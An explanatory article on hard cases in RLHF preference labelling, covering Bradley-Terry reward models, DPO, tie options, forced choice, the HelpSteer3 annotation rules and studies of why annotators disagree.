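# Hard cases in preference labelling: two good responses, two bad responses, and conflicting criteria

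## What is a preference label, and when is it hard to give?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Chatbot developers collect thousands of these labels and train language models on them so that the models write more of what people prefer. This practice is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of training methods that convert human comparisons into a numerical signal. Preference labels are appealing partly because people can often compare two answers more easily than an expert can write an exemplary one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

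The annotator is the person who compares the responses. In some datasets, a language model called an AI judge compares or scores them instead. Many comparisons take a few seconds because one response answers the question and the other doesn't. Others are hard because both responses are good, both are bad, or one is more helpful while the other is safer or more accurate. The annotator often has to pick one anyway, and the resulting label doesn't show that the choice was hard.

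### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A gives eleven minutes, explains how to cool the egg, lists shorter times for softer yolks and adds a tip on peeling. Response B reads, in full, "About eleven minutes, then into cold water." Both are sound. The annotator reads them and marks A as better. The dataset stores this as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response (A) and the rejected response (B). In some tasks, the annotator also records a preference strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The simplest format does not record the annotator's reason.

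How preference labels are used depends on the training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 labelled pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, the language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from the version trained on the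 sample answers.

The effect on behaviour was large enough that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the reward model was trained on many labels that another annotator would have reversed.

A single label on an egg question has almost no effect on a trained model. But if annotators repeatedly pick the longer of two sound answers, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and the language model will write longer answers, even for people who only wanted to know how many minutes to cook an egg.

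### A formula for comparisons

To train a reward model on labels, developers need a rule that connects two rewards to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses, and their difference is the reward gap. If the long egg answer has a reward of 2 and the short one a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers the long answer. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula allows only two outcomes, so it does not include ties unless someone extends it.

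Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, it lowers the loss −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is 0.69 at a reward gap of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but disagreement among annotators keeps the gap from growing without limit. If they choose the long answer in 73% of similar pairs and the short one in the rest, a gap of about 1 fits best. A reward gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, which need not match how much better that response is. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a large one that annotators disagree about.

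The probability in the formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If both rewards in the egg example were 10 higher, they would be 12 and 11, and if both were 10 lower, they would be −8 and −9. In each case the gap would still be 1 and the probability still 0.73. Because a preference label records only which response is better, two excellent answers can produce the same label with the same probability as two dreadful ones, and a developer can't tell from any number of such labels whether either response is good.

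Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions lead to identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount may be different for every prompt, so the labels do not determine whether the better answer about eggs deserves a higher score than the worse answer about tax law. A network that scores all prompts with the same parameters may still learn some notion of absolute quality, but the loss does not require it. Ouyang and colleagues addressed the same problem by shifting all rewards so that the contractors' sample answers averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole model, but it does not establish whether the two responses in a particular pair are any good. During evaluation, their annotators did rate individual answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and flag invented facts, but the comparison loss cannot use ratings of this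 kind.

For many purposes the omission does little harm. A chatbot has to give some answer to each prompt, and choosing one requires only the order of the possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards lead to the same ideal trained model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The omission matters more when the annotator finds both responses unacceptable. The label then records which response is less bad, but doesn't show that a good answer would look different from both.

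Votes from the public suggest that people judge whether an answer is acceptable separately from which answer is better. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the site's votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both are bad". For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The analysis controlled for prompt language, difficulty and changes to the website, though the data did not include the text of the prompts. On this evidence, visitors' standard for an acceptable answer changed, while their view of which answer was better did not. Ordinary preference labels would have missed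 this change because they record only which answer is better.

Bradley-Terry is also only an approximation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind it, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C), and notes that both fail in practice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula as the basis of most reward models for chatbots and reports that, in Chatbot Arena votes, the stronger of two closely related models wins more often than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B, where their results against other models implied 60.3%. Training data often pairs two responses from the same model, which are even more alike. The formula may misjudge those pairs too, but the paper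 notes that this is a hypothesis its data cannot test.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on preference pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / πref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / πref(rejected)) )

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). π is the probability the model in training gives a response, πref is the probability a frozen reference copy gives it, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both relative to the reference. The push is stronger when the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. For the egg pair, the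 long answer becomes more likely and the short one less likely, even though nothing was wrong with the short one.

DPO inherits Bradley-Terry's insensitivity to absolute quality, and depends on it. Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the reward of a response as β log(π/πref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and takes a great deal of computation. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels, leaving a loss that is practical to compute. For the same reason, the loss would not change if training halved the probability of both responses.

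When training starts, a pair that the annotator agonised over also usually has the same weight as one with an obvious winner. This is because the model and its reference copy start out identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

### Three hard cases

The egg pair is a close pair, meaning its two responses are nearly equal in quality, and both are good. Which is better depends on whether the user wants a number or a short lesson, and the annotator can't tell from the prompt. In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one response and cannot declare a tie, so the label records a guess about the user as if it were a difference in quality.

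In the Moon pair, a user asks in what year people first landed on the Moon. Response A is "1968" and response B is "1959". The right answer is 1969, so this is a both-bad pair, meaning that neither response is acceptable. An annotator may reasonably choose A because it is closer. Training on that label with DPO makes 1968 more likely relative to 1959, but the label contains no information about the right answer. Only an outside option, a label that rejects every response shown, would let the annotator record that both are wrong.

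In the tablets pair, a user wants to come off an antidepressant and asks how to do it. Response A gives a complete week-by-week schedule of smaller doses without asking which drug the user takes or how long they have taken it. Response B warns against stopping suddenly and tells the user to plan the reduction with the prescribing doctor, but offers no schedule. The responses differ clearly, since A is fuller and B is safer. For a single label to have a definite meaning, the annotator needs a trade-off rule, which is an instruction about which criterion takes priority. Without one, "B is better" might mean that B is safer, that B is clearer, or that the annotator dislikes long schedules.

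Real datasets contain pairs much like these. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other complies.

### How common are they?

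UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, gives one measure of how often two responses are close in quality. GPT-4, acting as an AI judge, scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) counted 383,000 pairs in the dataset and found that 17.0% had identical quality scores. One such pair is about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both responses name ballet, describe her as a dancer and choreographer, and credit her with founding the Royal Ballet. They differ in word order and in a line that reads "Confidence: 95%". Both scored 8.5, but a popular version of the dataset prepared for training lists one as chosen and the other as rejected.

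The other measure comes from human annotators. MultiPref, a 2024 dataset, contains about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people. Zhang and colleagues found clear disagreement about which response was better in roughly 39% of pairs. They left out pairs on which every annotator declared a tie or had only a slight preference.

The two numbers measure different kinds of difficulty. Equal scores from one AI judge do not prove that people would see no difference, and four annotators can split over a pair that each of them found easy. Both numbers also describe datasets from 2023 and 2024, with responses from the models of that time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark for AI judges, human annotators declared a tie on overall quality for 13.8% of English pairs, 2.0% of Hindi pairs and 33.5% of Urdu pairs. This spread probably reflects how different annotators use the tie label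 as well as how similar the responses were. The same annotators called 96.0% of the English pairs a tie on safety. Helpfulness and safety can conflict only when safety favours one of the responses, so at most 4% of these English pairs could resemble the tablets pair.

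## How should an annotator choose between two good responses?

The annotator of the egg pair has to give one label to two sound answers. The right label depends on the project, because developers have written different rules for near-equal responses. Some let the annotator declare a tie. Others require a choice but let the annotator mark the preference as very weak, and the rules for one large dataset break ties by length.

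### Published rules

OpenAI encouraged ties when it built InstructGPT. Contractors ranking the responses to a prompt could give two of similar quality the same rank, so the long and short egg answers could share first place.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on a family of open chat models, Meta required annotators to pick one of two responses and then grade their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". An annotator who thinks the egg answers are equally good still has to pick one, but can use the fourth grade to tell the developer that the preference is weak or uncertain.

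Some developers collect weak preferences and then discard them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a preference scale whose lowest grade is "marginally better", but Meta trained only on pairs with one of the top two grades. In 2022, Anthropic left out ties and all preferences of the weakest strength, according to one of its papers, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect alignment data.

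Several more recent guidelines include a tie. For *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere had annotators score each response from 1 to 5 and then choose among five options, with "Tie" in the middle. The form in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) offers Response A, Response B or Tie. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has the most explicit instructions. It tells annotators to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied. Annotators may also choose "Tie" instead of forcing a preference between equivalent answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) goes further on formatting and asks annotators to evaluate content rather than presentation.

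Most of these recent projects used the labels to compare finished models or to check automatic scores, whereas Meta was collecting training data, which probably explains part of the difference. People comparing models need to know when a new one is no better, but a tie has no direct use in training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. InstructGPT is an exception, since OpenAI encouraged ties in an interface that supplied training data.

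### The HelpSteer3 scale

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, has the most detailed public rules for close pairs. It contains more than 40,000 pairs labelled by over 6,400 annotators. Each annotator first scores each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, then picks one of six grades to compare the two. Negative grades favour Response 1 and positive grades favour Response 2. The scale has no zero, though a separate option covers pairs in which neither response is valid.

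| Grade | Meaning | Difference in overall score | When it fits two correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | Slightly better | 0 or 1 | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, or the annotator sees a tie |
| −2 or 2 | Better | 1 or 2 | One response is significantly clearer or better formatted |
| −3 or 3 | Much better | 2 or more | Readability and formatting differ greatly |

If the scores differ by 1, the annotator may call the better response "slightly better" or "better". If they differ by 2, the annotator may call it "better" or "much better".

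Suppose the long egg answer is Response 1, the short one is Response 2, and the annotator gives both a 5. The difference is 0, so only the two "slightly better" grades remain. The annotator then compares the answers on correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language, in that order. Both are correct and clear. A small typo may now decide the preference, although annotators should otherwise ignore typos that don't hurt readability. If neither answer has a typo, the guidelines permit a preference based on length, and they tell annotators who consider the responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. The label is therefore 1, a slight preference for the short answer.

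The guidelines also allow annotators to choose based on complexity when everything else is tied. This tie-breaker will seldom apply, because two responses rarely have the same length.

An annotator who simply preferred the fuller answer would have labelled the pair the other way. But the tie-break applies only after the annotator has judged the answers equal. An annotator who finds the peeling tip useful might give the long answer a 5 and the short one a 4, and could then mark the long answer as "slightly better" or even "better". Another might consider the tip irrelevant and take a point off the long answer for clarity. Length can therefore affect the label either through the scores or, when they are equal, through the tie-break.

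A label of 1 also doesn't show whether the annotator saw a small difference in quality or saw none and applied the length rule. NVIDIA asked annotators for a short written justification, which might reveal the reason, but a reward model trained only on the grades can't use it. Meta's scale has a separate grade for "negligibly better / unsure", so a developer can at least identify many of the doubtful choices later.

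Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the same ban on ties to an AI judge. They trained language models to write an analysis of two responses and then grade them from 1 to 6. They prompted the models to differentiate the responses strictly even if their helpfulness scores are equal. The prompt has no rule favouring the shorter response.

### How several labels become one

Three to five people label each HelpSteer3 pair independently. The developers keep the three labels that agree most with each other and drop the pair if those three differ by more than 2 points. Otherwise, they average the three and round to the nearest whole number. Pairs that round to 0 stay in the published dataset, but the developers leave them out of reward-model training.

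If three annotators label the egg pair 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, and the pair drops out of training. If they choose 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1.33, which rounds to 1, and the pair stays in.

The same procedure removes careless labels, but with five annotators it can also turn a split vote on a close pair into a unanimous one. Suppose three people slightly prefer the short egg answer and two slightly prefer the long one. The procedure keeps the three labels that agree most, which are 1, 1 and 1, so the pair enters training with a label of 1 and the two dissenting labels are discarded. If annotators chose at random between the two "slightly better" grades, which real annotators don't, a pair would enter training 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% of the time with four and every time with five.

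Selecting labels because they agree is bound to raise measured agreement, so the raw figure is a better guide to how hard annotators found the task. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same six grades and averaging for an earlier NVIDIA dataset. It measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping disputed pairs raised this to 0.843, and also removing the pairs that averaged 0, which made up 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

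The habits of annotators may also depend on who hires them. HelpSteer3 has four subsets, and NVIDIA used the contractor Scale AI for three of them and the translation company Translated for the fourth. The averaged labels have noticeably different distributions:

| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Where labels cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 General and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat-1M | Near −2 and 2 |
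| HelpSteer3 Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3 Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference within HelpSteer3. Scale AI might explicitly or implicitly train its annotators to give stronger judgements, while Translated's annotators hedge more. Or the multilingual prompts might be easier, so different models gave more similar answers. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations users had shared before April 2023, when models were weaker and people may have asked simpler questions.

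Neither explanation fits all four rows. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the labels cluster near 0, so its annotators don't always give strong judgements. The Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels cluster near −2 and 2. Coding questions may reveal larger differences between models than other prompts of the same age, or Scale AI may have changed its training between the two datasets. Either way, a developer can't assume that "slightly better" means the same thing to two groups of annotators.

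### Does forcing a choice reveal real preferences?

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave annotators no tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference because they wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look closely at small differences. If ties are allowed, an annotator can choose one without comparing two long answers, and the label won't show whether the annotator compared them carefully.

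The dataset offers some support for this reasoning. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the averaged labels still showed a preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Two responses that both deserve a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale may still differ. But choosing at random would produce an apparent preference in at least a quarter of such pairs, so the figure probably overstates how often annotators saw a real difference. The study also had no comparison group with a tie button.

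Research on image quality provides clearer evidence that forced choices can detect small differences. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), observers compared original images with compressed copies. When they had to pick the better image, they chose the original 66.8% of the time, even though many of them may have felt they were guessing. A rating scale was significantly less sensitive to the same small differences.

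When people can't see a difference between two options, forcing them to choose produces noise. Xue and Wang (2012), in *Perceptual quality comparison between single-layer and scalable videos*, showed people pairs of short videos that differed only in how software encoded them. Ten people had to choose the better video in each pair, and their 540 votes split 276 to 264. Another six people saw the same pairs with a tie option and chose it in 239 of their 324 votes (74%). Their remaining votes split 38 to 47.

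One pair in this experiment shows how a forced choice can mislead. In the version without ties, one encoding of a city scene won 15 of 20 votes, enough to meet the experiment's threshold for a noticeable difference. When participants could choose a tie, the same pair received ten ties and one vote for each side. Chance alone should produce about one result as lopsided as the first among 27 comparisons of 20 votes each. Sixteen participants are too few to say how often people use a tie option in general, but a developer would draw very different conclusions about that pair from the two sets of votes.

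In a large crowdsourcing experiment on visual quality, adding a "not sure" option to forced choice also improved the results (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023, *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*). The option may benefit annotators too. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) notes that it had reduced stress and fatigue in earlier tests of image compression. However, none of these experiments used text, and reading two long chatbot answers differs from glancing at two images.

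Evidence from language models suggests that slight preferences are unreliable. Meta's helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs graded "significantly better" but on only 54.7% of those graded "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would give 50%. According to the report, annotators also agreed with each other less when the responses were similar, though the model may also have failed to detect subtle differences that the annotators saw.

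People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to their own past questions on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when the original preference was strong, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when it was slight. The sample is small enough that the gap could be due to chance. Still, these participants chose a slight preference when they could have declared a tie. People who see no difference but are forced to choose are unlikely to be more consistent.

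### Does a tie button solve the problem?

People tend to use a tie button where it makes sense. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena were more common when two models won about equally often. For the closest pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%. If voters declared ties mainly to save effort, the rate would depend much less on which models they were comparing.

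Food researchers sometimes give people two identical samples, called a placebo pair, and ask which tastes better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) did this with potato chips, orange juice and cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*. Most people reported a preference, even when they could answer "no preference". Rating scales produced somewhat fewer false preferences. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, describe the general effect as well established.

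A likely reason is that people who are asked to compare two samples assume that the samples differ. Researchers call cues like this request hidden demand characteristics. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* tested whether different instructions could remove them. Researchers often use the placebo pair to select people who ignore such cues, but this usually leaves only 20–35% of the original participants. With unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the cues, 80–90% remained.

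Showing an annotator two egg answers side by side also suggests that one must be better. The food research implies that adding a tie button may do little unless the instructions also make clear that ties are normal. OpenAI did this by encouraging ties, and *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* does it by stating that annotators need not force a preference. A labelling project could also insert a few pairs of identical responses as placebos. The share of annotators who claim a difference would show how much weight a slight preference deserves. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using placebo pairs to identify people who avoid the "no preference" option.

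Instructions can't make every group use the tie button the same way, as the uneven tie rates for Hindi and Urdu in the PRIMEAPE benchmark suggest. Forced choice has a similar problem, since NVIDIA's groups also differed in how often they chose the weak grades.

On balance, the evidence favours letting annotators mark a pair as equal, or at least giving them a grade that means "unsure". To catch small differences, a project can also ask annotators which response they lean towards, as Meta did. The developer can then decide whether to use these weak labels. That decision is harder with the HelpSteer3 scale because "slightly better" covers both small differences and ties.

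### How a tie-break on length can become a learned bias

The effect of a forced label on a reward model depends on how the annotator breaks the tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that annotators choose at random when two responses are equal, and argues that even then, the lack of a tie option distorts the strength of preference that the reward model learns. Random choices at least favour no particular kind of response, but if annotators follow a habit or a rule, their labels on equal pairs all favour the same kind.

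Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs one response is clearly better, and the better response is the shorter one half the time. The other 20 pairs are ties, and the annotators follow the instruction to prefer the shorter response. The shorter response therefore wins 60 pairs, made up of 40 clear pairs and all 20 ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model whose only input was length would best fit these labels by scoring the shorter response 0.41 higher, although length made no difference to quality in any pair.

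A real reward model sees the full text, and a very good one might learn that length matters only when the responses are otherwise equal. But the labels don't mark which pairs were ties, so the model may instead learn the simpler pattern that shorter responses earn more reward, and apply it to every prompt. Suppose a user asks for a full guide to boiling eggs, and the extra detail in the longer answer is worth 0.3 in reward. With a length penalty of 0.41, the shorter answer would still score higher. Reinforcement learning would then make the language model write shorter answers even for users who asked for detail.

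Annotators who habitually pick the longer answer teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. COSI 230B's *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university course slides, gives the same warning about a preference for polite answers. A rule that favours shorter answers may offset the length bias or overcorrect it, depending on how many pairs are ties and how strongly annotators favour length elsewhere.

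Averaging the labels, as HelpSteer3 does, doesn't remove the effect. If annotators disagree about a tied pair, their labels may average to 0, and the pair drops out. But if they all break the tie by choosing the shorter response, their labels are 1, 1 and 1, and the pair stays in. So the more consistently annotators apply the tie-break, the more ties enter the training data as apparent evidence that shorter responses are better.

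The size of the effect in HelpSteer3 is unclear. Wang and colleagues searched the annotators' justifications for keywords and found words about length or level of detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", in 31.2% of them. That is a large share for a criterion that, under the guidelines, should usually have no direct impact on the ranking. But the count includes praise for both longer and shorter answers, and it covers clear preferences as well as ties. To isolate the effect of the rule, two groups of annotators would have to label the same pairs, one told to prefer the shorter response in a tie and the other told to choose at random. A separate reward model would then have to be trained on each set of labels.

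## Does a tie mean equal, unsure or a matter of taste?

When an annotator marks a tie, the developer learns only that the annotator picked neither response. There are four possible reasons, each with different consequences for training.

A tie may mean the responses are equal. For example, the reward gap between two egg answers that differ only in word order should be 0.

The annotator may be unable to tell which response is better. Suppose a user asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable. One response says yes, the other says no, and the annotator has no legal training. One response is probably much better, but the annotator doesn't know which, so a gap of 0 would be wrong.

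The responses may be good in ways that can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a user asks for a poem about a grandmother's garden. Poem A is funny and rhymes, while Poem B is sad and doesn't. An annotator can fully understand both and still think neither is better.

A tie can also come from annotators with firm and opposite preferences. Suppose two people firmly prefer the 53-word answer about necklaces and two firmly prefer the 356-word one. None of them considers the answers tied, and the tie appears only when the developer combines their labels, as when opposed labels in HelpSteer3 average to 0.

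A single tie label covers all four cases, and draws on Chatbot Arena are ambiguous in the same way.

### Separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early project in which contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could pick the better clip, press "tie" if both looked about the same, or press "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

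When a labeller marked two clips as a tie, the reward model was trained to predict a 50% chance of each being preferred, which pulls the gap between their rewards towards 0. Pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the training data.

The difference between a tie and "can't tell" mattered in a task where the robot had to keep a pendulum pointing up. Contractors were told to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. A contractor who sees two fallen pendulums knows the clips are equally bad. A pendulum off the screen could be up or down, so training on that pair as a tie might teach the model that a success and a failure are worth the same.

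Christiano and colleagues call the pairs they left out "incomparable", but the instructions describe confusion, so contractors mostly used the button for these pairs when they were unsure which clip was better. They had no button for clips that were good in different ways. They seldom needed one, because the instructions usually ranked the criteria. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and the height of its centre broke ties. Users who ask for a poem rarely rank their criteria like this.

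### A test for exact equality

Philosophers have a way to check whether two options are exactly equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the Small-Improvement Argument and credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. If A and B are exactly equal, anything better than A must also be better than B. So if a slightly improved version of A is better than A but not better than B, then A and B were not equal.

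Chang compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one.

The same test works on the two poems. Suppose the annotator declares a tie, and an editor then replaces one clumsy rhyme in Poem A, which the annotator agrees is an improvement. If the poems had been equal, the new version should now be better than Poem B. But the annotator may well still find neither better, because one improved rhyme doesn't settle whether a funny poem is better than a sad one.

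If two egg answers differ only in word order, a small improvement to one would make it the better answer. The HelpSteer3 guidelines rely on this when they let a small typo decide between otherwise equal responses. Applied to the poems, the same rule would let a typo decide between the funny poem and the sad one.

The test also shows a limit of reward models. A reward is a single number, so if A and B have the same reward, any improvement that raises A's reward also raises it above B's. Suppose annotators prefer the improved Poem A to the original 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3. If the original poems have equal rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the improved version will also beat Poem B 95% of the time. If it wins only 55% of the time, no set of rewards can fit all the results. Chang similarly doubts that the standard utility functions in economics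 can represent preferences between such options.

Part of the mismatch could arise simply because two versions of the same poem differ in only one line, which makes the better one easy to spot. The Chatbot Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed also departed from the formula when the two models were closely related.

The main objection to the argument is that one poem may be better and the annotator can't see it. Chang considers this objection powerful and answers it with an example about taste. Someone who has tried a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. There seems to be no hidden fact about which drink tastes better to that person.

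Her reply works well when the question is which poem the annotator likes better, but less well when it is which poem is better in general. It doesn't help with the lease, where the law may determine the answer. The test can therefore show that two responses aren't equal, but a developer still has to find out whether the annotator lacked information.

Chang argues that options like these are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the worst sculptor. If a small difference in creativity can't make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, then Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Other philosophers hold that such options are incomparable,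 or that "better" is too vague to give an answer. Developers don't have to settle this dispute, because it isn't true on any of these three views that the poems are equal.

### Why annotators disagree

Finding firm and opposite preferences takes at least two annotators. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in the individual labels of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only with combined labels. MultiPref annotators could mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a score difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

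Annotators were clearly divided over which response was better in 24% of the 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 39% in MultiPref.

These pairs include cases where one annotator had a strong preference and another disagreed only weakly. Counting only pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it reduces the share to 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

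The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check how consistently they could apply the list. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
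|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
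| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Annotators may favour longer answers on average, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One pair, like the two garden poems, was a matter of taste. The user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the two responses were different nonsense poems. Another pair had an unclear prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt.

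Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This seriously challenges the usual practice of taking a majority vote and treating dissent as noise.

The evidence that annotators disagree is stronger than the evidence for why they do. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Almost any two responses differ in length, so it is easy to blame length for a disagreement that something else caused. Errors played a part in 14% and 24% of the divided pairs. Annotators can overlook an error or disagree about how serious it is, so more careful checking might settle some of those cases.

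### How reward models and AI judges treat divided pairs

A reward model that reflected these disagreements would give a large reward gap to pairs on which annotators agree, and a small one to ties and pairs on which they disagree. To test whether ordinary reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3 8B and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

A Bradley-Terry model's scores give a predicted probability, never below 0.5, that people would prefer the higher-scored response. A model trained on the combined MultiPref labels gave an average probability of 0.79 on pairs with a clear, unopposed preference and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label brought the averages closer to 0.5, at 0.67 for the clear preferences and 0.58 for the ties.

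Divided pairs looked much more like clear preferences than a developer would want. The researchers also trained a model on combined HelpSteer2 labels to predict scores from 1 to 5, and measured the average difference between its two predictions:

| Type of pair | Average difference in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Clear preference, no opposition | 1.57 |
| Most annotators see a tie | 0.86 |
| All divided pairs | 1.22 |
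| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The researchers describe the predicted gaps on divided pairs as similar to those on pairs with a clear preference. For this model, this is truer of strongly divided pairs than of divided pairs overall, whose average gap is halfway between those for clear preferences and ties. The predicted gap grew when opposition was stronger, although it should have shrunk. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards one side's taste almost as strongly as if everyone shared it.

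AI judges made a similar mistake. With a standard judging prompt, an AI judge named a winner in 76.0% of MultiPref pairs with significant preferences on both sides, slightly more than the 73.1% for pairs on which annotators agreed. The figure fell to 42.6% for pairs that most annotators had called a tie, so the judge often detected ties but not disagreement among annotators.

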